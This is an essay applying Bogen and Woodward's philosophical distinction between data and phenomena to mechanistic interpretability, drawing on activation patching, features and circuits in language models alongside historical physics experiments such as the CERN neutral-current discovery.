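# Bogen and Woodward's Distinction Between Data and Phenomena, Applied to Interpretability Evidence

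## Looking inside neural networks and the problem of theory-laden observation

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the internal computations of neural networks to explain how the networks produce their outputs. Their evidence consists largely of numbers they record while a network runs, and of the changes in output that follow when they alter some of those numbers. Philosophers of science have long worried that evidence of any kind is theory-laden. Collecting, describing and assessing evidence all depend on theoretical assumptions, so it is unclear how evidence can decide between theories, or outlast them. In 1988 the philosophers James Bogen and James Woodward proposed a distinction that bears on this worry, between data, the local records that an investigation produces, and phenomena, the stable features of the world that investigators infer from those records. Their examples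 came from subjects such as particle physics and psychology and did not include neural networks.

### A language model at work

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent model continues with "Mary". The model first splits the text into tokens (fourteen here), which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update to every list and adds it to that list. After the last layer, the model turns the last token's list into a probability for every possible next token.

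Weights are the numbers that training has fixed, and they stay the same whatever the text. Activations are the numbers that the network computes from its weights and one particular text, so they differ from input to input. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe the running list at each position as a shared channel, the residual stream, to which every component of a layer adds its output. Some of those components are attention heads. For each position, an attention head computes how much to draw on each position up to that point, and copies information across in those proportions. In the example, one or more heads must bring the name "Mary" from near the start of the sentence to the end, where the prediction takes place. The other main component, a feed-forward block, transforms each position separately. Since every component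 adds to the same list, the state at one position after twelve layers is a plain sum:

h₁₂ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a₁₂ + m₁₂)

Here h₀ is the list that the token started with, a₁ is what the attention heads of layer 1 add, m₁ is what that layer's feed-forward block adds, and so on for the later layers. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) Because the formula is a sum, researchers can ask what a single component contributed.

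Researchers use activation patching to test which activations affect the answer, since reading the activations does not show this. They run the model on the sentence above and store its activations. Then they run it on an altered sentence, "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the sensible continuation is "John". In this second run, they replace one activation, such as the output of a single attention head at the last position, with its stored value and let the rest of the computation proceed. If the model's prediction shifts towards "Mary", the output of that head affects which name the model produces.

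Finding out what an activation stands for is harder. Early work examined single neurons, the individual numbers inside a layer, and found that many of them respond strongly to several unrelated things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) reports the same problem with attention heads. Researchers have therefore turned to features. A feature is a property that researchers take a network to represent, and they usually identify it with a direction in the activations, meaning a fixed pattern of proportions across many neurons. To measure how strongly the feature is present, they multiply the direction φ and the activation h entry by entry and add up the results. Barez and colleagues also ask that turning the feature up or down should change the behaviour that goes with it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al.,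 2025) points out that researchers use "feature" sometimes for the direction inside the model and sometimes for what the direction represents in the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge.

The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Much of its appeal comes from the superposition hypothesis, which says that a network represents more features than its lists of activations have entries by giving the features directions that are nearly at right angles. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models. Neurons can respond to unrelated things even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own, and dictionary methods can find interpretable features where there is no superposition. The success of a sparse autoencoder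 therefore supports the superposition hypothesis less than it may seem to.

A circuit is a set of connected network parts that researchers think carries out a particular behaviour. The parts may be attention heads, feed-forward blocks or features, and information passes between them through the connections. A stock example is the Mary-and-John sentence, for which Barez and colleagues cite a circuit that Wang and colleagues described in 2023 for picking out the person who receives something. Sharkey and colleagues compare this work to reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, guess what each part does, and test the guess. When the test fails, the fault may lie with the guess or with how they divided the network, and they can't tell which from the test alone.

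### Why philosophers gave up theory-neutral observation

A theory-neutral observation would depend on no theory and so could serve every rival theory equally well. The logical empiricists, who dominated the philosophy of science for much of the twentieth century, wanted science to rest on such observations. They thought of testing as comparing sentences deduced from a theory with sentences reporting what an observer found. Carl Hempel, one of the logical empiricists, preferred reports of publicly checkable facts, such as a pointer lining up with a mark on a dial, to reports of private sensations. People can hardly be wrong about how things seem to them, but nobody else can check what they report. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) recounts that evidence open to everyone was also a political answer to the Nazi doctrine that Jews and Aryans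 need different physics.

The search for a pure observation language failed, and most philosophers have abandoned it. One problem was internal to the project. Norton (2025), in *The Terminal Obsession*, summarises Wilfrid Sellars's argument that a foundation for knowledge has to be independent of everything else one believes, yet also has to support those other beliefs, and that these two demands are in tension. Ordinary measurements pose an equally serious problem. A thermometer reading of 39 degrees is evidence of a fever only if thermometers of that kind, used in that way, track body temperature. If they did not, the reading would not be good evidence, even for a nurse who had never considered the question. This dependence does not come from human eyesight, so using a machine to observe does not remove it.

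In this broad sense all evidence is theory-laden, but the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article questions why this should matter, since relying on true assumptions does no harm. An earlier version of the encyclopedia's *Theory and Observation in Science* concedes that this is "cold comfort" to investigators who cannot show that their assumptions are true. It adds that they can defend an assumption when someone challenges it, without having to secure every assumption for all time.

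### Perception, meaning and salience

The alarm about theory-ladenness came from stronger claims that Norwood Russell Hanson, Paul Feyerabend and Thomas Kuhn made between the late 1950s and the mid-1960s. These claims concern what people perceive, what observation words mean, and what investigators think worth recording. Later discussion often fails to distinguish them, though some pose a much more serious threat than others.

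Hanson (1958), in *Patterns of Discovery*, imagined Johannes Kepler, who held that the sun stands still, and Tycho Brahe, who held that it moves, watching the same dawn, and asked whether they see the same thing. He allowed that in some prior sense they must. Kuhn drew on an experiment by the psychologists Bruner and Postman, whose subjects, shown a trick playing card for a moment, reported an ordinary one. Siegel and Silins, in *Theory Dependence and Observation*, doubt that this is enough to show that expectations change how things look. The subjects may have misjudged the card without seeing it differently, and experience often resists belief. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines still look unequal to people who know they are equal. Fodor (1984), in *Observation Reconsidered*, used this sort of independence from belief to defend the neutrality of observation. He argued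 that observers with the same sensory equipment and the same stimulation will generally arrive at the same observational beliefs, whatever theory they favour.

People do not see only what they expect to see, so an observation can count against a theory its observer already holds. Siegel and Silins cite astronomers who had trained hard to see a distortion of Venus's image as it crossed the sun in 1874, and who mostly failed to see it. Expectation can still have a milder influence. In the 1920s Hans Pettersson's assistants, watching a screen for faint flashes from particle strikes, reported flashes from elements where Ernest Rutherford's laboratory found none. James Chadwick visited and, without telling them, switched the apparatus between its normal state and one in which no particle could reach the screen. They reported flashes at nearly the same rate in both. This simple check, which both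 laboratories accepted, showed that expectation had probably shaped the assistants' reports.

The claim about meaning is the dangerous one because, taken far enough, it implies that no experiment could decide between some theories. Kuhn suggested that scientists who think of heat as a fluid and scientists who think of it as molecular motion may mean different things by "temperature". Feyerabend went further and argued that if theories give observation sentences their meaning, then sufficiently different theories share no observation sentences, and "each theory will possess its own experience", in a phrase Norton quotes. The two sides would then have no common statement of an experiment's result.

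Norton considers this the most rigorous of the arguments but still thinks it fails. A test needs a description free only of the theories being compared, not of all theory. Investigators can usually get one by going back to an earlier stage of the measurement, which Norton calls winding back. For example, in 1851 Hippolyte Fizeau measured the speed of light in moving water. When water with refractive index n flows at speed v, the light gains only v(1 − 1/n²). Fizeau explained this by a partial dragging of the ether, the medium then thought to carry light. Einstein's relativity gives the same figure without an ether. Both sides could accept the result because it rests on refraction measurements, volumes of water and shifts in a pattern of light and dark bands. Similarly, Joseph Priestley mixed an unknown gas with nitric oxide over water and took the change in water level to measure phlogiston,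 the substance that burning was thought to release. Antoine Lavoisier came to think that the change measured oxygen, but he continued to report the same levels.

Cases like these are enough to refute the general claim that rival theories share no observations. They do not guarantee a common description in every dispute, and Norton accepts that winding back can be impossible when records are missing.

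The claim about salience is the most plausible and usually the least harmful. Kuhn contrasted Galileo with an imagined follower of Aristotle watching the same swinging stone. Galileo would time each swing and measure its angle. The Aristotelian would note the stone's weight, the height to which someone had raised it, and how long it took to come to rest. Neither set of measurements is false, and either observer could later take the other's measurements. The risk is that nobody notices what was left out. The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article repeats Elisabeth Lloyd's account of a researcher studying orgasm in female stumptail macaques, who used the males' heart rate as the signal to start recording. The researcher knew that most such orgasms occur during sex between females. The theory didn't make any reading false, but because of it, readings that would have been awkward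 for the theory were never taken.

A related worry is that a test becomes circular when the theory being tested helps to design it. Robert Millikan's oil-drop experiment assumed that electric charge comes in equal units and also supplied evidence that it does. Woodward replies that this assumption did not guarantee the result, since the measurements could have shown charges with no common unit. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article endorses his reply. We can therefore judge whether theory has compromised a test by checking whether the procedure could have produced a result that contradicted the theory.

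### Exact readings and the question of stability

Two researchers who run the same weights on the same tokens will read off the same activations, apart from rounding differences, whether or not they believe in superposition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, write that in this field "our observations are exactly precise and our experiments perfectly reproducible". This reproducibility makes activations seem at first like the neutral base for all other claims that Hempel was looking for, but it does not establish that they are neutral.

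Researchers report that a certain head carries a name forward, or that a certain direction represents a certain property, rather than reporting bare activations. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has twelve layers and represents each token at each layer with 768 numbers. For the 14-token Mary-and-John sentence, the residual stream alone yields 12 × 14 × 768 = 129,024 activations, and a reader would learn almost nothing from an accurate printout of them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi clearly distinguish features from such observations, comparing features to subatomic particles, unseen entities that researchers must posit to explain what they see.

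To cover that distance, researchers have to choose the altered sentence, the component to patch, the measure of the model's preference and the dictionary of directions. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, conclude that "measurements are not neutral" here any more than in other sciences, and cite evidence that patching results can vary with how researchers corrupt the input and which measure they apply. This does not contradict Ayonrinde and Jaburi, because a measurement can be exact even when only a particular theory gives anyone a reason to make it. Of the three worries, the one about perception hardly arises, since a computer keeps the record. The worry about salience still applies to the choice of what to patch, and the worry about meaning still applies to words like "feature".

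So neutral evidence is probably not available, and exact evidence is no substitute for it. A field might still have stable results, which researchers with different views can all accept and can keep when an explanation falls out of favour, much as Lavoisier kept Priestley's water-level readings. It is an open question whether evidence about the insides of networks can be stable without being neutral and, if so, which part of it is stable. In other sciences, Bogen and Woodward looked for stability in phenomena rather than data.

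Philosophers have already written about interpretability, but mostly without using Bogen and Woodward's distinction. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, urge AI researchers to borrow discovery strategies from the life sciences. Millière and Buckner connect interventions on networks with philosophical accounts of causal explanation, while Williams and colleagues discuss how to divide networks into parts, the nature of representation and the detection of deception. Norelli, Votsis and Williamson (2025) engage most closely with Bogen and Woodward in *The Interplay of Data, Models, and Theories in Machine Learning*, arguing against them that machine-learning models can link data and theory directly. However, their examples are models used as instruments in other sciences, for instance to predict lung cancer from scans, so the data are the scans rather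 than the network's activations. No published work appears to have set out in detail which parts of interpretability research are data and which are phenomena. Any such classification is an inference from two literatures that developed separately, and neither Bogen and Woodward nor the researchers who patch and decompose networks have endorsed it.

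## The distinction between data and phenomena

The logical empiricists and critics such as Kuhn and Hanson disagreed about observation, but both assumed that scientific theories predict and explain what people observe. Bogen and Woodward (1988) reject this assumption in *Saving the Phenomena*. They argue that theories explain phenomena, most of which nobody observes. Investigators observe data, which theories usually do not explain in any detail and do not need to.

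In the companion paper *Data and Phenomena*, Woodward (1989) adds that phenomena are general as well as stable, and that a theory might explain or predict them. Data are, roughly, whatever a measuring or recording device registers in a form that people can perceive and check. A photograph of particle tracks and a reaction time in a memory experiment are both data. The particle and the memory effect are phenomena.

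### The melting point of lead

The philosopher Ernest Nagel cited the law that lead melts at 327 degrees C as an example of a law about observable things. Bogen and Woodward reply that nobody observes that lead melts at this temperature. To measure the melting point, an experimenter puts finely powdered lead into a thin tube and fixes a temperature sensor to the outside. When the sample begins to melt, the tube changes colour and the experimenter notes the reading. But a small gap always separates the lead from the sensor, the experimenter may notice the change a moment late, and the lead may not be quite pure. Repeated readings therefore differ a little, even when the equipment works properly.

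Woodward later wrote this situation as a formula, in a restatement of the distinction that he published in 2011:

dᵢ = f(M, uᵢ)

Here dᵢ is one reading, M is the true melting point, which is the same every time, and uᵢ stands for everything else that affected that particular reading. In the simplest case the other causes just push the reading up or down, so that dᵢ = M + uᵢ. The mean of n readings is then

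mean = M + (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n

If the disturbances are independent, roughly equal in size and as likely to be positive as negative, they tend to cancel, and the second term shrinks towards zero as the readings accumulate. The usual measure of the remaining uncertainty is the standard error, s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the readings and n is the number of readings. Suppose five readings are 327.2, 327.4, 327.6, 327.6 and 327.7 degrees. Their mean is 327.5 and the standard error is about 0.1, so the experimenter reports 327.5 ± 0.1 degrees, although none of the readings was 327.5.

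The experimenter can do all this without knowing any of the uᵢ. A theory of how lead atoms hold together might explain why M is close to 327, but it could not explain why the second reading was 327.4, because that reading also depended on the gap beside the sensor and on how closely someone was watching the tube.

The method does require assumptions about the disturbances as a group. If the sensor reads half a degree high every time, the mean settles at M + 0.5, and taking more readings only makes the experimenter more confident of a wrong figure. The experimenter has to rule out such an error separately, for instance by testing the sensor on a substance with a known melting point.

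Bogen and Woodward don't see what anyone would learn from calling the calculation of a mean "theory-laden observation". The difficulties are statistical ones, namely how to estimate M and how far off the estimate is likely to be. Even a complete account of what people perceive when they look at a thermometer would not help with either.

### Neutral currents at CERN

In measurements of lead's melting point, disturbances scatter the readings around the true value. A worse problem arises in some experiments, where a disturbance produces the same kind of record as the phenomenon. Bogen and Woodward's main example is the discovery of weak neutral currents in 1973.

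According to the dominant model of the 1960s, particles that interact through the weak force always exchange electric charge. A newer theory by Steven Weinberg and Abdus Salam, which unites the weak force with electromagnetism, also predicted neutral currents, which are weak interactions in which no charge passes. A team at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, looked for them by firing neutrinos into Gargamelle, a large bubble chamber. This is a tank of superheated liquid in which charged particles leave trails of bubbles for a camera to record. Neutrinos have no charge and leave no trail, but one that strikes a proton or neutron in the liquid sets off a short shower of other particles. In the familiar charged interaction, the neutrino also turns into a muon, which leaves a long straight track. In a neutral current, it remains a neutrino and leaves no track, so the photograph shows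 only the shower.

The team took about 290,000 photographs, and Bogen and Woodward put the number of candidates for neutral currents at roughly 100. Haidt (2023), in slides for a CERN symposium, counts 102 candidates in 83,000 photographs taken with a neutrino beam and another 64 in 207,000 taken with an antineutrino beam. Bogen and Woodward's figure therefore seems to cover only the neutrino photographs.

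A shower without a muon does not prove that a neutral current occurred, since neutrons produce such showers too. Neutrinos from the beam also struck the equipment around the chamber and knocked out neutrons. A neutron has no charge, so it enters the chamber unseen and sets off a shower when it hits something in the liquid. The team had to show that neutrons could not account for all the candidate events. They could not calculate the number of neutrons from basic principles, because nobody yet had the necessary theory of the strong force, which governs how neutrons travel through matter, and because they did not fully know the properties of the beam and the surrounding equipment.

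They set an upper limit instead. Some photographs showed both an ordinary interaction, muon included, and a separate shower from a neutron that the interaction had knocked loose. The team could count these associated showers and then estimate how many more neutron showers to expect from interactions outside the picture. A participant's account, CERN Courier's *Neutral currents* (2003), gives a one-dimensional version of the estimate, with distances in grams of material per square centimetre. The usable length of the chamber was 600, and a neutron travelled about 135 in the liquid before it interacted. Neutrons that reached the chamber from the shielding came from a layer about 300 thick. An interaction inside the chamber could produce a visible neutron shower if it took place anywhere except roughly the last 135. The ratio of neutron showers with an unseen origin to those with a visible one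 was therefore about

300 / (600 − 135) ≈ 0.65

The article gives a figure of 0.7. The film contained about six candidates for every associated shower, so neutrons could account for only about a tenth of the candidates.

The candidates' positions seemed to offer a simpler test. Neutrons interact soon after they enter the liquid, so their showers should cluster near the walls, whereas neutrinos should produce showers evenly throughout. The candidates were spread evenly, and Bogen and Woodward count this in favour of neutral currents. However, Haidt (2004), in *The discovery of the weak neutral currents*, recalls that he and another team member, Jack Fry, disputed the argument at the time. The neutrino beam was broad, so it also struck the magnet coils around the chamber, and neutrons came in from the side along its whole length. A fast neutron also knocks other particles loose in a cascade,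 which reaches further than a single neutron would. Neutrons might therefore have produced an even spread too.

Fry and Haidt spent the following months on a computer simulation that included the cascades, the shape of the beam and the layout of the equipment. They took all the inputs from measurements, with no free parameters, and by July 1973 they had concluded that neutrons explained only a small fraction of the candidates. When critics attacked their treatment of the cascade, the team fired protons of known momentum into the chamber and photographed the resulting cascades, which matched the prediction.

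Bogen and Woodward conclude that the team dealt with the neutrons without giving a systematic explanation of them. Haidt's account supports this only if "explanation" is taken in a demanding sense. The simulation contained much causal detail about where neutrons came from and what happened to them, but it used measured numbers where there was no theory of the strong force to use. It also predicted a total, so nobody had to establish whether a neutron had caused a particular shower, such as the one in the thirty-eighth photograph in Bogen and Woodward's example.

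Meanwhile a team at the National Accelerator Laboratory in the United States, now Fermilab, was looking for the same phenomenon in very different data, the patterns of discharge in electronic detectors. Their apparatus recorded showers at the front and muons at the back, behind a thick layer of steel. Some muons escaped at wide angles, so ordinary interactions looked like neutral currents. To catch more of these muons, the team put a muon detector behind about 30 centimetres of steel instead of 1.25 metres. Particles from the showers then came through the steel and registered as muons, so real neutral currents looked like ordinary interactions. CERN Courier reports that the measured ratio of neutral to charged interactions fell from 0.29 ± 0.09 to 0.05 ± 0.05, consistent with no neutral currents. Many physicists stopped trusting the CERN result. The American team had underestimated the leakage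 through the steel by more than a factor of two, and when they corrected for it in 1974, the neutral-current signal reappeared.

### How to tell data from phenomena

An item of data has many causes, most of them peculiar to one experiment. A Gargamelle photograph depended on the beam, the shielding, the liquid, the timing of the camera and the developing of the film. Brenda Milner's studies of patients with frontal lobe damage relied partly on surgeons' drawings of the tissue they had removed, and each drawing depended on whether the surgeon remembered what he had seen or what he believed he had cut out. A phenomenon results from a manageably small number of causes that can occur together in many places. Neutral currents, for example, occur in radioactive decay as well as in laboratories, but photographs like Gargamelle's require a bubble chamber.

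Investigators should be able to detect a real phenomenon in more than one way. If an effect appears only in one specialised body of data, or varies greatly with the detection method, they have reason to suspect an artefact. A real effect should also become clearer as instruments improve. In the late 1960s the physicist Joseph Weber reported that large metal bars in his laboratory were vibrating in response to gravitational waves. Years of modifications did not make his signal stand out clearly from the noise, and other groups with more sensitive equipment found nothing. Physicists detected gravitational waves in 2015, but Weber's data were still not reliable evidence for them.

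People also make different kinds of mistakes about data and phenomena. Woodward observes that, apart from fraud, mistakes about data are mostly simple ones, such as misreading a dial or swapping two digits. Someone who has recorded every number correctly can still be wrong about the phenomenon because they didn't control for a rival cause or chose their statistics poorly.

Data serve as evidence for claims about phenomena, and those claims serve in turn as evidence for explanatory theories. Scientific work therefore has three levels:

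| Subject | Data | Phenomenon | Explanatory theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melting of lead | Scattered thermometer readings | Melting point near 327 °C | Theory of the metal's structure |
| Weak force | Bubble-chamber photographs; detector discharges | Neutral currents | Weinberg and Salam's theory |
| The sun | Counts of radioactive argon in an underground tank | Rate at which the sun emits neutrinos | Theory of nuclear reactions in the sun |
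| Short-term memory | Reaction times and error rates | Better recall of the last items in a list | Several rivals, none well established |

As the last row suggests, a field can have solid phenomena without a theory that deserves belief. Woodward saw cognitive psychology this way in 1989. A field can also have plenty of data but no clear phenomena. Woodward mentions surveys of political attitudes, in which many people's answers change with the wording and order of the questions. The political scientist Philip Converse suspected that many respondents had no stable attitude to measure and had answered only because someone asked them.

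Bogen and Woodward hold that a phenomenon can be an object, event, process or state, provided that it has these general features and can play this part in explanation and prediction. But they insist that phenomena are part of the world, not just part of how people describe it.

### Why reliability does not depend on explaining the data

When Bogen and Woodward deny that theories explain data, they mean systematic explanation, which shows in detail how the thing explained depends on the factors cited. They accept that scientists explain data all the time in a trivial sense. If a neutral current helped to cause a photograph, then "there was a neutral current" partly explains the photograph. Similarly, it is true but not a systematic explanation to say that gases obey the gas laws because of how their molecules interact. James Clerk Maxwell and Ludwig Boltzmann gave a systematic explanation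 when they derived an approximation to the laws from assumptions about how molecules move and collide. Good explanations of this kind also unify many different facts under a few principles. An explanation of the Gargamelle photographs would have to include so much about one tank and one camera that it would cover hardly anything else.

There is an obvious objection. Surely nobody can trust a photograph as evidence without being able to explain how it came about? Bogen and Woodward's answer is also their argument for the stability of science, and it runs as follows:

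1. Data are reliable evidence for a phenomenon if investigators have controlled for other causes that could produce similar data, have found that the result repeats, have tested their equipment and have analysed the data soundly.
2. Investigators can do all of these things without a systematic explanation of the data.
3. An explanation of the data does not guarantee that they are reliable.
4. Judging whether data are reliable is therefore largely a separate task from explaining them.
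5. Theories about fundamental causes have often changed dramatically. If the reliability of data depended on such theories, claims about phenomena would often collapse along with them.
6. Such collapses are rare, and the separation between judging reliability and explaining data accounts for this.

Most of the support for the second premise comes from cases. Ray Davis used a tank of cleaning fluid a mile underground to count neutrinos from the sun, which turned chlorine in the fluid into radioactive argon. Cosmic rays can do the same, and on the surface no calculation could have corrected for them. The rock above the tank blocked most of them, so nobody had to work out their effects in detail. To check whether he was losing argon when he flushed it out of the tank, Davis released a known number of argon atoms into the tank and recovered the proportion he expected.

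Physicists drew sound conclusions from bubble chamber tracks for several years before they understood how the bubbles formed. Donald Glaser, who invented the chamber in 1952–53, thought that bubbles formed because electric charges repelled one another. They form because the passing particle deposits heat, but physicists gave a correct account only in 1958. Ian Hacking similarly points out that biologists used microscopes successfully before anyone understood how they form an image.

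For the third premise, Woodward gives the example of a faulty microscope. The specimen helps cause the distorted image, and someone might be able to explain how the distortion arises, but the image is still misleading. Data can also be useless for practical reasons. Physicists knew that the W and Z particles, which CERN was looking for in 1983, would leave traces in a bubble chamber, but they used electronic detectors because finding the evidence on film would have meant picking out one photograph from many millions.

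These cases show that investigators can do without a full theory of their instruments, but not that they can do without any correct beliefs about them. Glaser was wrong about how a charged particle makes bubbles but right that it does. If the bubbles had formed at random, the tracks would have been worthless as evidence. Woodward accepts that large enough mistakes about the causes of data can undermine claims about reliability. The independence is therefore a matter of degree, so the fourth step needs the word "largely".

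The claim that collapses are rare is harder to assess, because it is a generalisation about the history of science that Bogen and Woodward support with examples rather than a survey. Samuel Schindler has objected that theory sometimes plays a larger part in picking out phenomena than they allow. Woodward concedes that claims about phenomena are sometimes wrong, at least in the short run, and asserts continuity mainly for those backed by replication, careful control of error and detection by several methods. He expects that any future theory of the weak force will have to account for neutral currents, just as any replacement for general relativity will have to account for the bending of starlight by the sun.

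He also argues that findings of this sort should be more secure than theories. If two instruments that work on different principles both indicate neutral currents, then either neutral currents exist or two unrelated faults happened to produce the same false result. Physicists often know enough about their instruments to judge that coincidence unlikely. People defend explanatory theories similarly, by saying that a theory could hardly predict so many phenomena correctly and still be badly wrong. But that depends on whether some other theory, perhaps one nobody has thought of, predicts the same phenomena. In the nineteenth century, the wave theory of light turned out to explain many effects that people had thought required a particle theory. A list of possible instrument faults may also be incomplete, but it is usually much easier to check than the range of possible theories.

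### Inference to the best explanation

Many philosophers hold that people infer a conclusion from evidence because that conclusion best explains the evidence. This "inference to the best explanation" appears to conflict with the claim that scientists can judge data without explaining them. Bogen and Woodward reply that the phrase covers two different ideas.

For photographs to be evidence of neutral currents, neutral currents must be among their causes, and rival causes such as stray neutrons must not account for them. Bogen and Woodward think this condition is probably correct. But it gives investigators little guidance, because they still need a way to find out whether it holds. Meeting the condition is also not enough for reliability, since a neutral current might help cause a photograph too cluttered for anyone to use.

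The more ambitious idea is a method for choosing what to believe. Investigators ask which hypothesis would, if true, give the most unified, general and detailed explanation of the evidence, and they treat that explanatory merit as a reason to believe it. Bogen and Woodward leave open whether this is ever a good method, but they deny that all inference from evidence takes this form. They also deny that the CERN physicists reasoned this way. The physicists worked out how many showers neutrons could have produced, rather than comparing how elegantly different hypotheses explained their photographs.

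Parapsychology shows why the distinction matters. The sociologist Trevor Pinch complained that critics of telepathy experiments had no unified alternative explanation of the results, only a mixture of fraud, unconscious cues and chance. His complaint would be fair if we should always accept the best explanation of the data. On Bogen and Woodward's view, the critics only have to show that the experiments failed to rule out cheating or chance, or that the results did not repeat. They do not have to explain the results, because until there is reliable evidence of a phenomenon, there is nothing for a theory to explain.

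### Woodward's corrections of 2011

In his 2011 restatement, Woodward withdrew some of the original claims, judging the statements about what is "typical" too strong. The earlier papers had repeatedly said that theories typically explain phenomena and typically do not explain data, which is a claim about how often this happens across all of science. The argument about reliability does not depend on that claim. If some well-conducted research reaches sound conclusions without explaining its data, then sound research does not require explaining the data, however common it may be to do so.

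He also allowed that phenomena may be observable. The 1988 paper had said that for the most part they are not, although it mentioned early astronomers, who tried to explain what they saw in the sky. The concession changes little, because investigators can still establish a phenomenon that nobody can perceive.

His remaining point was that no inference runs from data alone to a phenomenon. It always has the form

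evidence + empirical assumptions → claim about a phenomenon

In the lead example, the evidence is the set of readings, and the assumptions are that the errors are independent and balance out. At CERN, the evidence was the count of candidates, and the assumptions concerned how far neutrons travel and what happens when they collide. This is more a change of emphasis than of mind, since Woodward had already written in 1989 that every such inference needs assumptions going well beyond the data. It does clarify his position against critics such as James McAllister, who objects that any set of data contains endlessly many patterns, so investigators must choose which ones to count as phenomena. Woodward answers that investigators always have more than the data to draw on when they make these inferences.

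The assumptions make the evidence theory-laden in the broad sense that a thermometer reading is, but they need not come from the theory that the phenomenon will later help to test. The assumptions about lead concern errors in measuring temperature, and two physicists with rival theories of metals can share them. Both can then accept a melting point of 327.5 ± 0.1 degrees, which they would have to revise if the sensor turned out to read high, but not if one theory replaced the other. Something similar happened at Fermilab, where neutral currents seemed to vanish because of a false assumption about 30 centimetres of steel, although the theories of the weak force had not changed.

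## Activation records and single interventions as data

A bubble chamber records something other than itself, whereas a network's activations are numbers it computes anyway, which researchers store. The stored numbers still have the main properties that Bogen and Woodward attribute to data. Anyone who has the weights can check them. They serve as evidence for something else, since researchers don't study the 129,024 activations of the Mary-and-John sentence for their own sake. Many local causes shape each activation. The token and every component at its position add to the final list, so an entry in it may reflect punctuation, grammar and topic as well as the names that interest the researcher.

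Patching runs resemble laboratory data even more closely, because they happen only if someone arranges them. Ordinary use of a model never mixes activations from two texts. Bogen and Woodward stress that useful data rarely occur naturally. Investigators need plenty of data that they can classify and analyse, and they accept complicated set-ups to get them. Some physicists at CERN first wanted to study neutrinos scattering off electrons, a simple process with little background. It happened too rarely, so they turned to collisions with protons and neutrons, which were more common but less well understood. Researchers who patch language models make similar compromises. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, used sentences in which each name is exactly one token, so that the original and altered sentences line up position by position, although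 few ordinary sentences fit such a template.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher runs a model on the Mary-and-John sentence (the clean prompt) and on an altered prompt in which Mary, not John, gives the drink. Before computing probabilities, the model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. The researcher's output score, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", is 3.5 on the clean prompt and −3.5 on the altered prompt. The difference between two tokens' logits is the natural logarithm of the odds between them, so the model favours "Mary" by about 33 to 1 on the clean prompt and "John" by the same odds on the altered prompt.

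The researcher then patches the clean output of one attention head at the last position into the altered run. The score rises to 1.4, which means odds of about 4 to 1 in favour of "Mary". Zhang and Nanda divide such a change by the gap between the two unpatched runs:

effect = (patched − altered) / (clean − altered) = (1.4 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 4.9 / 7 = 0.70

An effect of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and an effect of 1 means that it fully restored the clean score. It is tempting to conclude that this head does 70% of the work, but the 0.70 depends on several things besides the head:

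- the wording of the sentence
- the choice of altered prompt
- the token position at which the researcher patches
- the output measure
- the type of replacement

The result depends on the output measure. Suppose, for simplicity, that the two names share all the probability. The probability of "Mary" is then 0.97 in the clean run, 0.03 in the altered run and 0.80 in the patched run. The same formula now gives (0.80 − 0.03) / (0.97 − 0.03) = 0.82, although neither the head nor the run has changed.

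A small denominator can also distort the measured effect. If the clean and altered scores differed by only 0.1, a patch that moved the score by 0.5 would have an "effect" of 5. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found something similar when they tested how well proposed circuits reproduced a model's behaviour on single sentences. Their error measure, which should be close to 0, reached 20 on one sentence. Such extreme values mostly occurred where the full model's scores on the two prompts barely differed, so the cause was division by a small number rather than a bad circuit.

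### How experimental choices change the result

Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of altering a prompt. One swaps a key word for a similar word, as in the example. The other adds large random numbers, or noise, to the list of numbers that represents the word. They patched feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, on factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, and earlier researchers had taken a peak like this as a sign of where the model recalls facts. The peak was hardly noticeable with swapped words. Across their settings, noise gave peaks two to five times as high as swapped words did.

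Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise damages the network's normal working as well as removing information. In GPT-2 small, a group of heads known as name movers copies a name to the end of the sentence. On clean prompts, these heads gave the correct name 0.58 of their attention on average. With noise, they gave the two names similar shares, 0.26 and 0.21. Zhang and Nanda then restored the earlier heads that largely control the name movers. This brought back the whole score after a swap (an effect of 1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). They call this evidence tentative, but it is a good reason to prefer swaps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, similarly recommends removing the relevant information while changing the rest of the prompt as little as possible, because otherwise a patch may restore the score by accident.

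The results also depend on which word is swapped. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second mention of the giver, as in the invented example, they found at most one of the three main name movers. When they changed the two names at the start of the sentence, almost all their techniques found all three. In their explanation, changing the later name shows where the model tracks which name appears twice or the position of the other name, while changing the earlier names shows where it handles the names themselves.

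Measuring effects by probability can also miss a head that works against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average, which for a harmful head here meant below −0.027. The probability of the correct name in the altered run was already only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. One head that earlier work had identified as harmful scored −0.022, so it was not detected using probability, but it was detected using the difference in logits. The choice of measure also affected the comparison between token positions. On the factual prompts with swapped words, patches at the last token of the subject had 4.33 times the total effect of patches at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by the difference in logits.

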